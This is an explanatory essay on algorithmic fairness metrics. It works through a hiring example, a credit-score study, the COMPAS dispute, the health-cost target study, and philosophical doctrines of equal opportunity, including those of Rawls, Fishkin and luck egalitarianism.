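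Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this by training 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, with and without built-in fairness constraints. They took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds by group. At every level of inequality in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others. Hardt helped invent the method under test, but the comparison was thorough and accounted for some rival methods having started from better models. It did not cover images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible. Cruz and Hardt point out that the experiment doesn't show whether anyone should equalize error rates.

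### Who pays for poor predictions

Changing a threshold only moves a group along its curve. Raising the curve requires better information, such as a test that works as well for group B as for group A. In the example, the employer therefore has to classify group A no better than it can classify group B. Hardt and colleagues write that under equalized odds, a lender "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group". When two curves cross, one group sets the limit at low false positive rates and the other at high ones.

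Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage. With a single threshold, the employer's ignorance means that 40% of good workers in group B lose a job they would have done well. After the correction only 20% do, as in group A, but the employer hires more people who do badly. They describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can do something about it. If the employer found a test that let it reach 80% and 20% in group B, its cost would fall from 555 to 445, which is lower than before the correction. The incentive to find such a test remains strong even if group B is tiny, because the employer must still match group B's error rates when it selects from group A.

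The argument works best when mistakes hurt the decision maker more than anyone else. A bad hire costs the firm money and gives the recruit at least some wages. But a loan to someone who cannot repay it hurts the borrower as well as the bank, and a missed cancer hurts the patient far more than the hospital. The employer must also be able to improve its predictions. Otherwise it will keep losing money, and no good worker in group B will gain from the coin tosses in group A. Hardt and colleagues recommend the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

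### The credit-score study

To estimate what the different tests would cost a lender, Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850. A person counted as a defaulter if, within the following 18 to 24 months, they failed to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days. They compared Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people.

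The study's hypothetical lender makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. Lending to a defaulter therefore costs it about 4.6 times as much (82 divided by 18) as refusing someone who would repay. The study calculates the most profitable thresholds under each rule.

| Rule | What the lender equalizes | Share of maximum profit |
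|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group has its most profitable threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal-opportunity metric | Approval rates among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among non-defaulters, and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rates among all applicants | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would have repaid, it left black people much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage. The equal-opportunity metric removed the gap between groups at less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds cost over twice as much as the equal-opportunity metric because the scores were most accurate for white people and the lender could not use the extra accuracy. It also made loans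 slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

These percentages depend on the study's assumptions. The study uses default on *any* account as the target to show the difference between equalized odds and the equal-opportunity metric more clearly. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on a particular new loan, so a real lender's costs could be quite different. The order of the results is easier to trust than the numbers. A lender that must satisfy equalized odds can never make more money than one that must satisfy only one of its two conditions, and demographic parity is expensive when base rates are far apart. The figures also cover only the lender's profit, not the later effects of a loan or refusal on the applicant.

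### Different thresholds for different groups

Both versions of the correction require the employer to treat people differently even when they have the same prospects. To satisfy the equal-opportunity metric, the employer turns away 210 applicants from group A who each have a 43% chance of doing well, and hires 200 from group B who each have a 30% chance. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, note that this seems to violate formal equality of opportunity, since the decision depends on a characteristic that ought to be irrelevant. An American employer who used race or sex this way would probably also break the 1991 ban on separate cut-off scores.

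Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness. The employer's single threshold treated people with the same chance of doing well alike, yet the true positive rates were 80% for Group A and 60% for Group B. An error rate is an average over a whole group, including people far from the threshold. Group A's true positive rate is high largely because 390 of its 600 good workers are in the top band, where no sensible threshold would exclude them, while Group B has no such band. When the chances of success are spread differently in two groups, an accurate score with one threshold will normally produce different error rates.

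Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that helps, and then apply one threshold to everybody. They accept that this is only a starting point. Different thresholds may be justified if the same mistake does more harm in one group, if a bank wants to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, or if a college believes that a diverse student body benefits all its students. But they see no reason to expect thresholds chosen for such purposes to make error rates equal.

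This argument is strong when the scores are good and weaker when they are not. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employer whose managers mark down everyone in one group by about the same amount. Equally good workers from that group then get lower scores, so a single threshold holds them to a higher standard, and a lower threshold for the group restores equal treatment. Careless scoring can have a similar effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Even if its scores are right on average for each neighbourhood and it applies one threshold to everyone, it will refuse reliable borrowers from minority groups who live in risky areas. Comparing true positive rates would probably expose this. An auditor who finds a gap in error rates therefore has a reason to check how the bank makes its predictions, but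 cannot yet conclude that it discriminates.

### Deciding by coin toss

The employer in the example decides 340 applications from group A by coin toss, so two people with identical records can get opposite answers. Weerts and colleagues object that people expect reasons for a serious decision, and that nobody can hold a decision maker to account for a random outcome. They also point out that the procedure doesn't limit how wide the random band can be, so in an extreme case it could cover a whole group. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues studied a related method that withholds the predictions of randomly chosen people. They expected most practitioners to object to it, especially in health care and criminal justice.

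It is only partly true in the example to reply that people in the band are borderline cases anyway, so the score gives little reason to prefer one to another. Applicants with a 69% chance of doing well face the same coin flip as applicants with a 43% chance. Weerts and colleagues add that a score near the threshold may reflect a badly fitted model or too little data rather than real uncertainty about the person.

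Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) make a more ambitious case for randomization in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who held that people have a *claim* to a good when fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one overrides the other's claim, while a lottery at least gives both a chance. Broome thought it implausible that someone with an only slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he favoured weighted lotteries, in which stronger claims bring better odds. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so an employer who always picks the highest scores will keep making the same mistakes about the same people.

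Their argument is a good defence of lotteries in general, but it does not fit the correction procedure very well. A weighted lottery would include both groups, give the 69% applicants better odds than the 43% applicants, and give the low band some chance, since that band contains 30 good workers. The procedure uses chance only to make two averages match, and in the example it tosses coins only for people in group A.

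However, banning coin tosses can make decisions less accurate. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are to accept everyone or reject everyone. Both are wrong half the time, while a partly random rule that also satisfies parity is wrong three-eighths of the time. Instead of equalized odds, a decision maker who rejects coin tosses can use the equal-opportunity metric, which Hardt and colleagues showed does not need them if the scores are fine-grained enough.

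### Levelling down

Philosophers have long objected that some forms of egalitarianism approve of making the better-off worse off, even if nobody gains. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply this levelling-down objection to fairness metrics. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first flag more of the uncertain cases among black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains after the hospital has done this as far as it reasonably can, the only way left to equalize the true positive rates is to reclassify some white patients from high risk to low risk. More white patients then go without care, and no black patient benefits.

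This is a normal result of requiring equal rates and the best possible accuracy at the same time. Changing the decisions about which the model is least confident closes a gap with the least loss of accuracy, and both groups have such cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both, the gap between men and women closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. Standard reports often don't show this, because they give only the difference between the groups and not each group's rate.

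The objection is more serious for some goods than for others. Weerts and colleagues observe that when interviews are limited, a place that one group loses can go to someone in another, who may benefit, but missing one patient's cancer does not help any other patient. In the hiring example, the coin tosses even give group A 40 extra jobs, all to people who would do badly. The employer loses, as do the 65 people in the high band who would otherwise have been hired.

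Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with minimum rates. An employer required to hire at least 80% of the good workers in every group would hire 560 people from group A and 450 from group B, with no coin tosses. Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that only raising a group's rate can reduce accuracy more than raising one group's rate and lowering the other's until they match, because it means overruling predictions the model is more confident in. Somebody also has to decide what the minimum should be, a choice that requiring equal rates avoids.

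They do not object to measuring the gaps, and consider the equal-opportunity metric a helpful warning that a system may be harming one group more than another. Hardt and colleagues took a similar view from the start, writing that passing their test "should not be considered a conclusive *proof of fairness*", partly because two systems with very different causal histories can produce identical numbers. They added that failing it does not prove unfairness either. They meant the test to find possible problems for experts in the field to investigate.

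### Missing outcomes for rejected people

Even as a warning, the equalized odds test requires outcomes that decision makers usually lack for the people they rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, if an employer knows the job performance only of the people it hired and calculates its error rates from them alone, its true and false positive rates will both be 100% in every group. It will then pass the test regardless of how it chose whom to hire.

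Analysts more often test a new rule on people whom an older rule accepted. The results look sensible, but if the older rule turned away many good workers from group B, those workers are missing from the calculation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that this check cannot detect disparities among the people rejected.

One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes. Lenders have long done this, calling it "reject inference", for example by assuming that rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar people who got loans. The assumption fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons that are not in the data. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) found that most methods for building fair classifiers had no way to handle missing outcomes.

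Near-random assignment sometimes provides better evidence. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) studied bail decisions in New York City, where the assignment of defendants to judges is close to random and some judges release far more people than others. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be about the rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would have detained. No judge is that lenient, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated the overall rate by extending the trend among the most lenient judges.

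They found that a conventional algorithm gave black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants who were equally likely to miss a court date or be rearrested if released. They then adjusted the algorithm's inputs to remove the gap and corrected for the missing outcomes. The new algorithm was also more accurate, with a mean squared error 12.1% lower, which they attribute to the correction for missing outcomes.

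Few employers could copy this method, since it needs many decision makers with different standards and nearly random assignment of cases. It also uses race to adjust the inputs, and Arnold and colleagues consider its legal status unclear. An algorithm that gives equally risky groups different scores may be open to a disparate-impact claim, while one that corrects for race may be open to a claim of intentional discrimination. The outcome they recovered still includes rearrest, which depends on whom the police choose to arrest as well as who commits a crime.

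## Where group differences come from and why the metrics conflict

When base rates differ, an employer who satisfies equalized odds will nearly always fail both demographic parity and predictive parity. These conflicts follow from arithmetic, but the choice between the metrics depends on why the base rates differ and whether the recorded outcomes are accurate.

### How large a gap equalized odds allows

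Write t for the true positive rate, f for the false positive rate and p for a group's base rate. The formula for the selection rate then becomes:

selection rate = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

Under equalized odds, t and f are the same in both groups. Subtracting group B's selection rate from group A's therefore cancels the f at the front and leaves:

gap in selection rates = (t − f) × gap in base rates

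With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, this gives the gap of 18 percentage points found earlier.

The factor t − f measures how well the employer tells good workers from poor ones. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for an employer who tosses a coin for every applicant. The selection gap disappears only if this factor is zero or the base rates are equal. Better prediction therefore worsens the conflict with demographic parity. If the employer improved t to 90% and f to 10%, the gap would grow to 24 points, and with perfect prediction it would reach 30.

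Because t − f cannot exceed 1, equalized odds limits the selection gap to the size of the base-rate gap. The employer's original single threshold, which had unequal error rates, produced a selection gap of 31 points, slightly more than the difference in qualifications.

### Equal error rates, unequal success rates

Predictive parity requires the same share of recruits in each group to do the job well. Under equalized odds in the example, that share was 86% for group A and 63% for group B.

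When error rates are equal, selection multiplies each group's ratio of good to poor workers by the same number, so unequal ratios stay unequal. Group A has 600 good applicants and 400 poor ones, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The employer is four times as likely to select a good applicant as a poor one, so the ratio among its recruits from group A is 6 to 1. Group B's ratio is 0.43 to 1 among applicants and 1.7 to 1 among recruits.

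Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the relation as a formula. If v is the share of selected people for whom the target is true, then:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

If v is the same in both groups and p is not, then t and f cannot both be the same unless the rule never selects a poor worker, in which case f is zero and v is 100% in every group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the tool must be perfectly accurate, which is stricter than necessary. An employer who hired 80% of the good workers in each group and no poor ones would satisfy both metrics, though few employers could do this.

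An employer can still make some of the rates match. The table is based on the assumption that the employer can pick out any mix of good and poor workers, so only arithmetic limits which rates it can match.

| What the employer equalizes | Selected from A and B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Share of recruits who do well, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both error rates | 560 and 380 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 20% | 86% and 63% |
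| True positive rate and success of recruits | 560 and 280 | 80% and 80% | 20% and 6% | 86% and 86% |
| Selection rate and success of recruits | 400 and 400 | 50% and 100% | 25% and 14% | 75% and 75% |

A related conflict affects scores. A score is calibrated if it matches the probability of the target in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in either group would do well. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, showed that a calibrated score generally cannot also give both groups the same average score among good workers and the same average score among poor workers.

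Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, which here is 0.6 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Suppose good workers average 0.8 in both groups. Poor workers must then average 0.3 in group A but only about 0.09 in group B. Both averages match across groups only if every good worker scores 1 and every poor worker scores 0.

Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity either. Suppose a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of succeeding in the job and a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance, in both groups, and the employer hires everyone with either score. If most recruits from group A scored 0.9 and most from group B scored 0.6, recruits from group A will succeed more often on average.

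### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates became famous through COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 and does not use race as an input. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. A false positive here is a defendant whom the program rated high risk but who did not reoffend.

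Chouldechova reanalysed the data, which covered two years of records for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants. Like ProPublica, she counted scores above 4 as high risk. Her regression results imply a false positive rate of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The program rated a little under half of the white reoffenders as low risk, and a much smaller share of the black reoffenders.

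Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, and other researchers showed that it was calibrated. Chouldechova's analysis found that both claims were at least approximately true. At ProPublica's cut-off, about 59% of the white defendants rated high risk reoffended, and the figure for black defendants was similar.

Both sides had correct figures. In these data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no program that made false positives could have satisfied both predictive parity and equalized odds. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low and suggested 7, but the error rates were still far apart at that cut-off. Chouldechova also compared defendants of the same age and sex with similar charges and criminal records. Among those who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.7 times as high for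 black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before adjusting for these factors.

If each high-risk rating added a year to a defendant's sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants. But to match the white false positive rate while keeping predictive parity, the program would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders.

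The impossibility results apply to exact equality. Chouldechova found that letting the success of predictions differ slightly between groups makes many more combinations of error rates possible, and she thought that giving up exact predictive parity might be the best choice in some cases. How officials use the scores also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a high false positive rate seems unfair to black inmates if it keeps them in prison, but not if officials use the score to offer them helpful services. Some philosophers argue that calibration alone matters for fairness, while others see the conflict between metrics as a sign that life chances were already unfair.

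Both sides also relied on recorded reoffending, which leaves out people whom the police never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the police catch reoffenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will be misleading. For example, suppose that 60% of each group really reoffended, and that the police caught 85% of the black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones. The recorded rates would then be 51% and 39%, the same as in the data. Nobody knows the real figures, so the data cannot show how much of the gap comes from differences in reoffending and how much from differences in policing.

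### Two histories behind the same table

The same uncertainty affects the hiring example, in which 60% of group A and 30% of group B would do the job well. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people in each group had the potential to do the job well, but half of those in group B went to schools that did not teach them the necessary skills. The employer measures performance accurately, and only 300 of every 1,000 applicants from group B can do the job today.

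Now suppose the schools were equally good, so 600 applicants in each group can do the job. The employer counts workers as good if their supervisors rate them well, but the supervisors underrate half of the capable workers in group B. Only 300 applicants from group B would get good ratings, so the employer's figures are the same as before.

A perfect predictor of these ratings selects 600 people from group A and 300 from group B, and its measured error rates are zero in both groups. If poor schooling caused the gap, the predictor has found everyone who can do the job. If biased ratings caused the gap, the employer has turned away 300 good workers from group B, and the actual true positive rates are 100% for group A and 50% for group B. Weerts and colleagues conclude that equal predictive performance cannot be a condition of fairness when the measurements are biased, because analysts calculate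 performance from those same measurements.

The drawbacks of demographic parity also depend on the cause of the group difference. Suppose an employer fills 900 places with 450 people from each group. If the problem is schooling, at least 150 of those hired from group B cannot do the job. If the problem is biased ratings, each group has 600 good workers, so the employer could in principle fill every place with one of them, but it would first have to find out whom the supervisors underrate. Better ratings would correct the bias directly, but they would not help people who never learned the skills.

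The computer scientist Reuben Binns proposed a similar pair of explanations for group differences in lending, which *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses. Suppose women have worse repayment records than men. Lenders may have allowed men more delays without recording them as late, in which case the records are wrong. Or women may find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents, in which case the records are right but the circumstances may be unjust.

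### Identical statistics from different causes

Hardt and colleagues proved that a test that uses only the target, the group and the score cannot detect some differences in causes. They constructed two scenarios with different causes and identical statistics. Both are easiest to follow as stories about a lender with two groups of borrowers of equal size, coded +1 and −1.

In one scenario, 88% of group +1 and 12% of group −1 would repay a loan. Each borrower's financial record equals +1 if they would repay and −1 if they would not, plus random noise. Because the noise makes the record only a rough guide, the lender can predict repayment better by also using the group. Its best score is the record plus the group code (+1 or −1). Two people with the same record therefore get different scores if they belong to different groups, which looks like profiling.

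In the other scenario, group affects income, and the chance of repaying depends only on income. The lender's best score is income, so two people with the same income get the same score, and few people would call this profiling.

Hardt and colleagues gave income the same distribution within each group as the best score has in the profiling scenario. They also made the chance of repaying at each income equal to the chance at the same score in the profiling scenario, which is 1/(1 + e^(−2 × score)). Every combination of group, score and repayment is then equally common in the two scenarios, so any test based only on those three variables must give the same result in both.

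The correction for equalized odds is also the same in both scenarios. It subtracts the group code from the score. In the profiling scenario, this removes the use of group and leaves the financial record. In the income scenario, it makes the lender treat people with the same income differently because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". An analyst who sees only the statistics cannot tell which effect the correction has.

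Data on the features would not settle the question, because income in this construction equals the record plus the group code, and the combined data fit either set of causes. The analyst needs outside knowledge about what the features mean and what causes what. The proof covers only a constructed pair of scenarios, so other pairs of histories may be distinguishable. For example, an employer that suspects its supervisors of bias could compare their ratings with an independent measure of output.

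### A target that misstated need

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used evidence of this kind to show, in the journal *Science*, that a program that helped choose American patients for extra care had a faulty target. The program was meant to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

The researchers had medical records as well as costs, and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so predicted costs made black patients look healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

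The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its calibration against costs would have revealed little wrong. The fault was in choosing cost as the target. The researchers needed the medical records to show that black patients were sicker.

### Worldviews

Usually nobody has a reliable second measure, so people who use fairness metrics have to make assumptions. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out to make these assumptions explicit. They distinguish the construct space, the qualities on which a decision maker would like to base a decision, from the observed space, the measurements available. A college may want students with grit, or perseverance towards a goal, but it can observe only something like a score on a grit questionnaire.

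They describe two opposing assumptions, or worldviews. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely match the qualities, so a gap in the measurements reflects a real gap. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same distribution of the qualities, so a large gap in the measurements must come from how the qualities are measured. As evidence that measurement can create such gaps, they cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, work differently for African American test takers.

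Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, worked out which metric suits which worldview. In their terms, a model amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in its selection rates is larger than the real gap in the quality that matters. They say a worldview supports a metric if the metric prevents amplification and still allows a perfect predictor of that quality.

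| Metric | If the groups are really equal | If the measurements are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Prevents amplification and allows perfect prediction | Prevents amplification but rules out perfect prediction |
| Equalized odds | Can allow amplification | Prevents amplification and allows perfect prediction |
| Predictive parity | Can allow amplification | Can allow amplification |
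| Calibration | Allows amplification once the user applies a threshold | Allows amplification once the user applies a threshold |

The results for equalized odds follow from the formula for the selection gap. If the measurements are accurate, the base-rate gap is real, and the selection gap under equalized odds is smaller. If biased ratings produced the whole base-rate gap, there is no real gap between the groups, and an employer can satisfy equalized odds while still selecting them at rates 18 points apart.

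Predictive parity has the opposite effect in the version that Yeom and Tschantz use, which also requires rejected people to be equally likely to do well in each group. Suppose that 90% of the people selected and 15% of the people rejected would do well, whatever their group. For these rates to match the number of good workers in each group, the employer must select 600 people from group A and 200 from group B. The selection gap is then 40 points, larger than the base-rate gap of 30. In general, this version of predictive parity makes the selection gap at least as large as the base-rate gap and sets no upper limit on it.

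Calibration fails for a different reason. If half of each group would do well, everyone in one group could have a calibrated score of 0.5, and nearly everyone in the other could have a very slightly higher one. A threshold between those two values would select almost all of the second group and nobody from the first.

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either worldview is often exactly true, and they propose intermediate ones. If a third of the 30-point gap in the hiring example is real, a selection gap of up to 10 points is acceptable, so the employer, with an 18-point gap, fails. If 60% of it is real, the limit is 18 points and the employer just passes. An intermediate worldview is more realistic than either extreme, but someone still has to estimate how much of the gap is real, and the employer's training data cannot provide that estimate.

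They also warn that avoiding amplification is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. A model could select equal shares of two equally qualified groups while judging everyone in one group correctly and everyone in the other incorrectly. A decision maker correcting a historical wrong might have good reason to favour the group that suffered it by more than the real gap between the groups.

### When unequal qualifications are themselves unjust

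Friedler and colleagues briefly mention a second meaning of "we're all equal." Groups may really differ in qualifications, but a decision maker may treat them as equal because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues do not separate the two meanings because both lead to the same mathematics.

Hertweck and colleagues add a stage before ability, people's potential at birth. They distinguish two ways in which groups with equal potential can end up with unequal records, because the moral arguments about each differ. "Life's bias" covers the circumstances that turn equal potential into unequal ability. For example, members of a poorer group may have to take odd jobs while others gain experience in unpaid internships. "Measurement bias" covers errors in recording people's abilities.

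One argument for treating measurement errors and unequal circumstances alike is based on responsibility. People are not responsible for mistakes that others make in measuring them, so it seems unfair that those mistakes should put them at a disadvantage. They are not responsible for the circumstances of their birth and upbringing either. If this lack of responsibility is a good reason to correct for biased ratings, it also seems a good reason to correct for bad schools.

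Hertweck and colleagues do not think that all of life's bias is unjust. Parents who read bedtime stories to their children give them an advantage, and many people see nothing wrong with that, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. Extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of a genetic disease is also unequal but just. Which inequalities count as unjust depends on the theory of justice. Luck egalitarians object to any inequality for which people are not responsible. John Rawls accepted some inequalities that come from natural talent, provided that social class does not influence them and the worst-off members of society benefit.

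With this qualification, the most plausible rule is that a decision maker should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or unjust circumstances have produced unequal abilities. Under this rule, the employer in the hiring example should use parity whether the group difference comes from biased ratings or unjustly bad schools. The rule is harder to defend when the schools are the cause, because parity then denies some people in group A jobs they could have done.

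Hertweck and colleagues reject the rule themselves because of two counterexamples. In one, discrimination has left the mothers in a green group poor, so they live near polluting factories and their children more often develop a painful, life-shortening disorder. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect predictor identifies who needs it. All the conditions for parity hold, since the children had equal potential and unjust circumstances caused the difference. If 20 of every 1,000 children in the green group and 10 of every 1,000 in an orange group need treatment, parity would mean leaving 10 green children untreated, treating 10 healthy orange children, or some mixture of the two. This would benefit no one, so nobody has reason to complain about the unequal treatment rates.

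The other counterexample shows that parity can seem right even where there has been no injustice. After a flood, drones sent to save as many lives as possible go mainly to a crowded city, where most of the orange group lives, and rarely to the suburbs, where most of the green group lives. An orange resident is ten times as likely to be rescued. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, so the groups' rescue rates should at least be brought closer together, even if people chose freely where to live and the change makes the rescue less efficient. They admit that this example is less secure than the medical one. Someone who thinks the number of lives saved should decide the matter will reject it.

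Both examples suggest that the effect of a decision on each person matters as well as the cause of the gap. Weerts and colleagues accept the argument for demographic parity when potential is equal and a favourable decision benefits everyone who receives it. They add that when the benefit depends on whether the prediction is correct, as with a loan or a risky treatment, equal selection rates may distribute the benefits very unequally.

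Equalized odds does not always solve this problem. Suppose a system makes mistakes equally often in two groups, but mostly approves people it should reject in one group and rejects people it should approve in the other. If both mistakes do the same harm, the groups suffer equally, yet the system violates equalized odds because its false positive and false negative rates differ between them. In hiring, the argument for demographic parity is stronger for interviews than for final job offers. An interview benefits almost any reasonably qualified applicant, but a recruit who cannot do the work may soon lose the job.

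## The critique: a fair contest is not a fair chance in life

An employer choosing between demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity is choosing how to judge applicants. Arif Khan and colleagues, who drew the contrast between fair contests and fair life chances, argue that this choice leaves out most of what equal opportunity requires. They start from Fishkin's division of equal opportunity into three domains.

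### Three domains of opportunity

One domain of equal opportunity is the single decision, such as who gets a job, a loan or a college place. A second is the schooling, training and other experience through which people develop the ability to compete. The third is the range of options a person has over a lifetime.

Fishkin's example of winter sports illustrates all three. A fair Olympic tryout needs only unbiased judges. But few American children can train in luge, bobsled or skeleton, because the United States has just two tracks, in Lake Placid, New York, and Park City, Utah. A girl in Florida with the potential to win a skiing medal may never form the ambition, because nobody she knows skis. Still, she has many other good careers open, while the children in the warrior society have only one, so losing is far worse for them.

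Equal training would not solve the problem of too few options. Brookings' *Bottlenecks*, an essay on the same theory, describes a hypothetical, completely fair test at age eighteen that permanently decides who gets the most desirable jobs. Even if every child had prepared equally well, those who failed would have no second chance.

Fairness metrics cover only a single decision. An auditor of the Olympic tryouts could check whether the judges chose the same share of good skiers from Florida as from Utah. The girl in Florida would not be in the data, because she never tried out. If she had, the auditor would correctly have counted her as a poor skier.

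### Before and after the contest

Arif Khan and colleagues identify two ways a fair contest can preserve an unfair advantage. In the "before" problem, people turn their advantages into qualifications before the contest starts, as the warriors' children do. In the "after" problem, the winners gain training and experience that help them win the next contest, while the losers fall further behind.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021), an earlier version of the argument, combines the two problems in an example about investment banking. Women at a bank get fewer responsibilities, smaller portfolios and slower promotions than men. The bank then fills a senior post strictly on merit, and a man gets it because he has the better record. The post gives him more experience, which makes him a stronger candidate for the next one. In time, the difference in qualifications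 seems to explain why men hold the senior posts, and the original discrimination is hard to see. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering". American law forbids discrimination in on-the-job training, but it allows employers to choose between people on the basis of skills gained through unequal training.

The 2021 paper's example of the "after" problem is a lender who sees a bad credit record and offers a loan at an extortionate interest rate. The high rate makes default more likely, and a default worsens the record, so the next offer is even worse.

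Most decisions come after one contest and before another. Fishkin calls the resulting difficulty the problem of the starting gate, according to a review of his book *Bottlenecks* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Wherever a society places the gate, each result beyond it also brings new opportunities, so inequality starts to build up again.

An auditor could respond by applying the metrics to earlier decisions, such as which bankers received the large portfolios. This might well reveal unfairness at the bank, since its managers made those decisions and it probably has records of them. But this approach would do little about advantages from childhood. No official decides which children will have parents who can afford tutors, so there is no selection rate to check.

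### Four doctrines and the metrics attached to them

Arif Khan and colleagues sort ideas of equal opportunity into four doctrines, and attach metrics to two of them.

The simplest way to apply formal equality of opportunity is to hide irrelevant facts from the decision maker, but this can backfire. "Ban the Box" laws in the United States stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of an application. Arif Khan and colleagues cite a 2018 field study by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr, which found that employers without this information guessed from group membership who had a record. This hurt young black men with no record and helped white applicants who had one. Khan and colleagues therefore associate formal equality of opportunity with calibration and predictive parity rather than with hiding information.

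Under Fishkin's "formal-plus" doctrine, if a test predictably underestimates how well members of one group will perform, the selector should give them bonus points. Fishkin's purpose is to "make more accurate predictions" about who will do best, so this is still a rule for a fair contest. Arif Khan and colleagues associate equalized odds and the equal-opportunity metric with formal-plus.

Luck egalitarians want results to reflect effort and choice, not circumstances. Arif Khan and colleagues apply this idea using Roemer's method of comparing people only with others in similar circumstances.

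Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity is that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever social position they were born into. Rawls thought nobody deserves their luck in the "natural lottery", which distributes talent, or the "social lottery", which distributes starting positions. Fair equality of opportunity addresses the social lottery. His difference principle, which requires social inequalities to benefit the worst-off, limits the effects of both lotteries. Equal basic liberties take priority over fair equality of opportunity, which takes priority over the difference principle.

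Arif Khan and colleagues use an example about two college applicants, Alice and Bob, to compare the doctrines. Alice's group scores lower than Bob's on the admissions test, and they stipulate that the cause is unequal circumstances, not unequal talent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the college normally requires a score of 70. Alice scores 60 and Bob scores 75, and each has outscored 80% of their own group.

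| Doctrine | What fairness requires | Metrics attached | Decision about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Judge people on the qualifications they have | Calibration, predictive parity | Reject her |
| Formal-plus | Correct tests that underrate a group | Equalized odds, equal-opportunity metric | Admit her if the test underrates her group by at least 10 points |
| Luck egalitarian | Correct for past effects of circumstances | None of these | Admit her, because she ranks as high in her group as Bob does in his |
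| Rawls | Give equally talented people equal prospects | None of these | Admit her, and provide tutoring and a scholarship |

Formal-plus and luck egalitarian colleges can both admit Alice, but for different reasons. A formal-plus college thinks 60 is the wrong score because she will do better than it predicts. A luck egalitarian college may accept that the score is accurate and still think it unfair to hold it against her.

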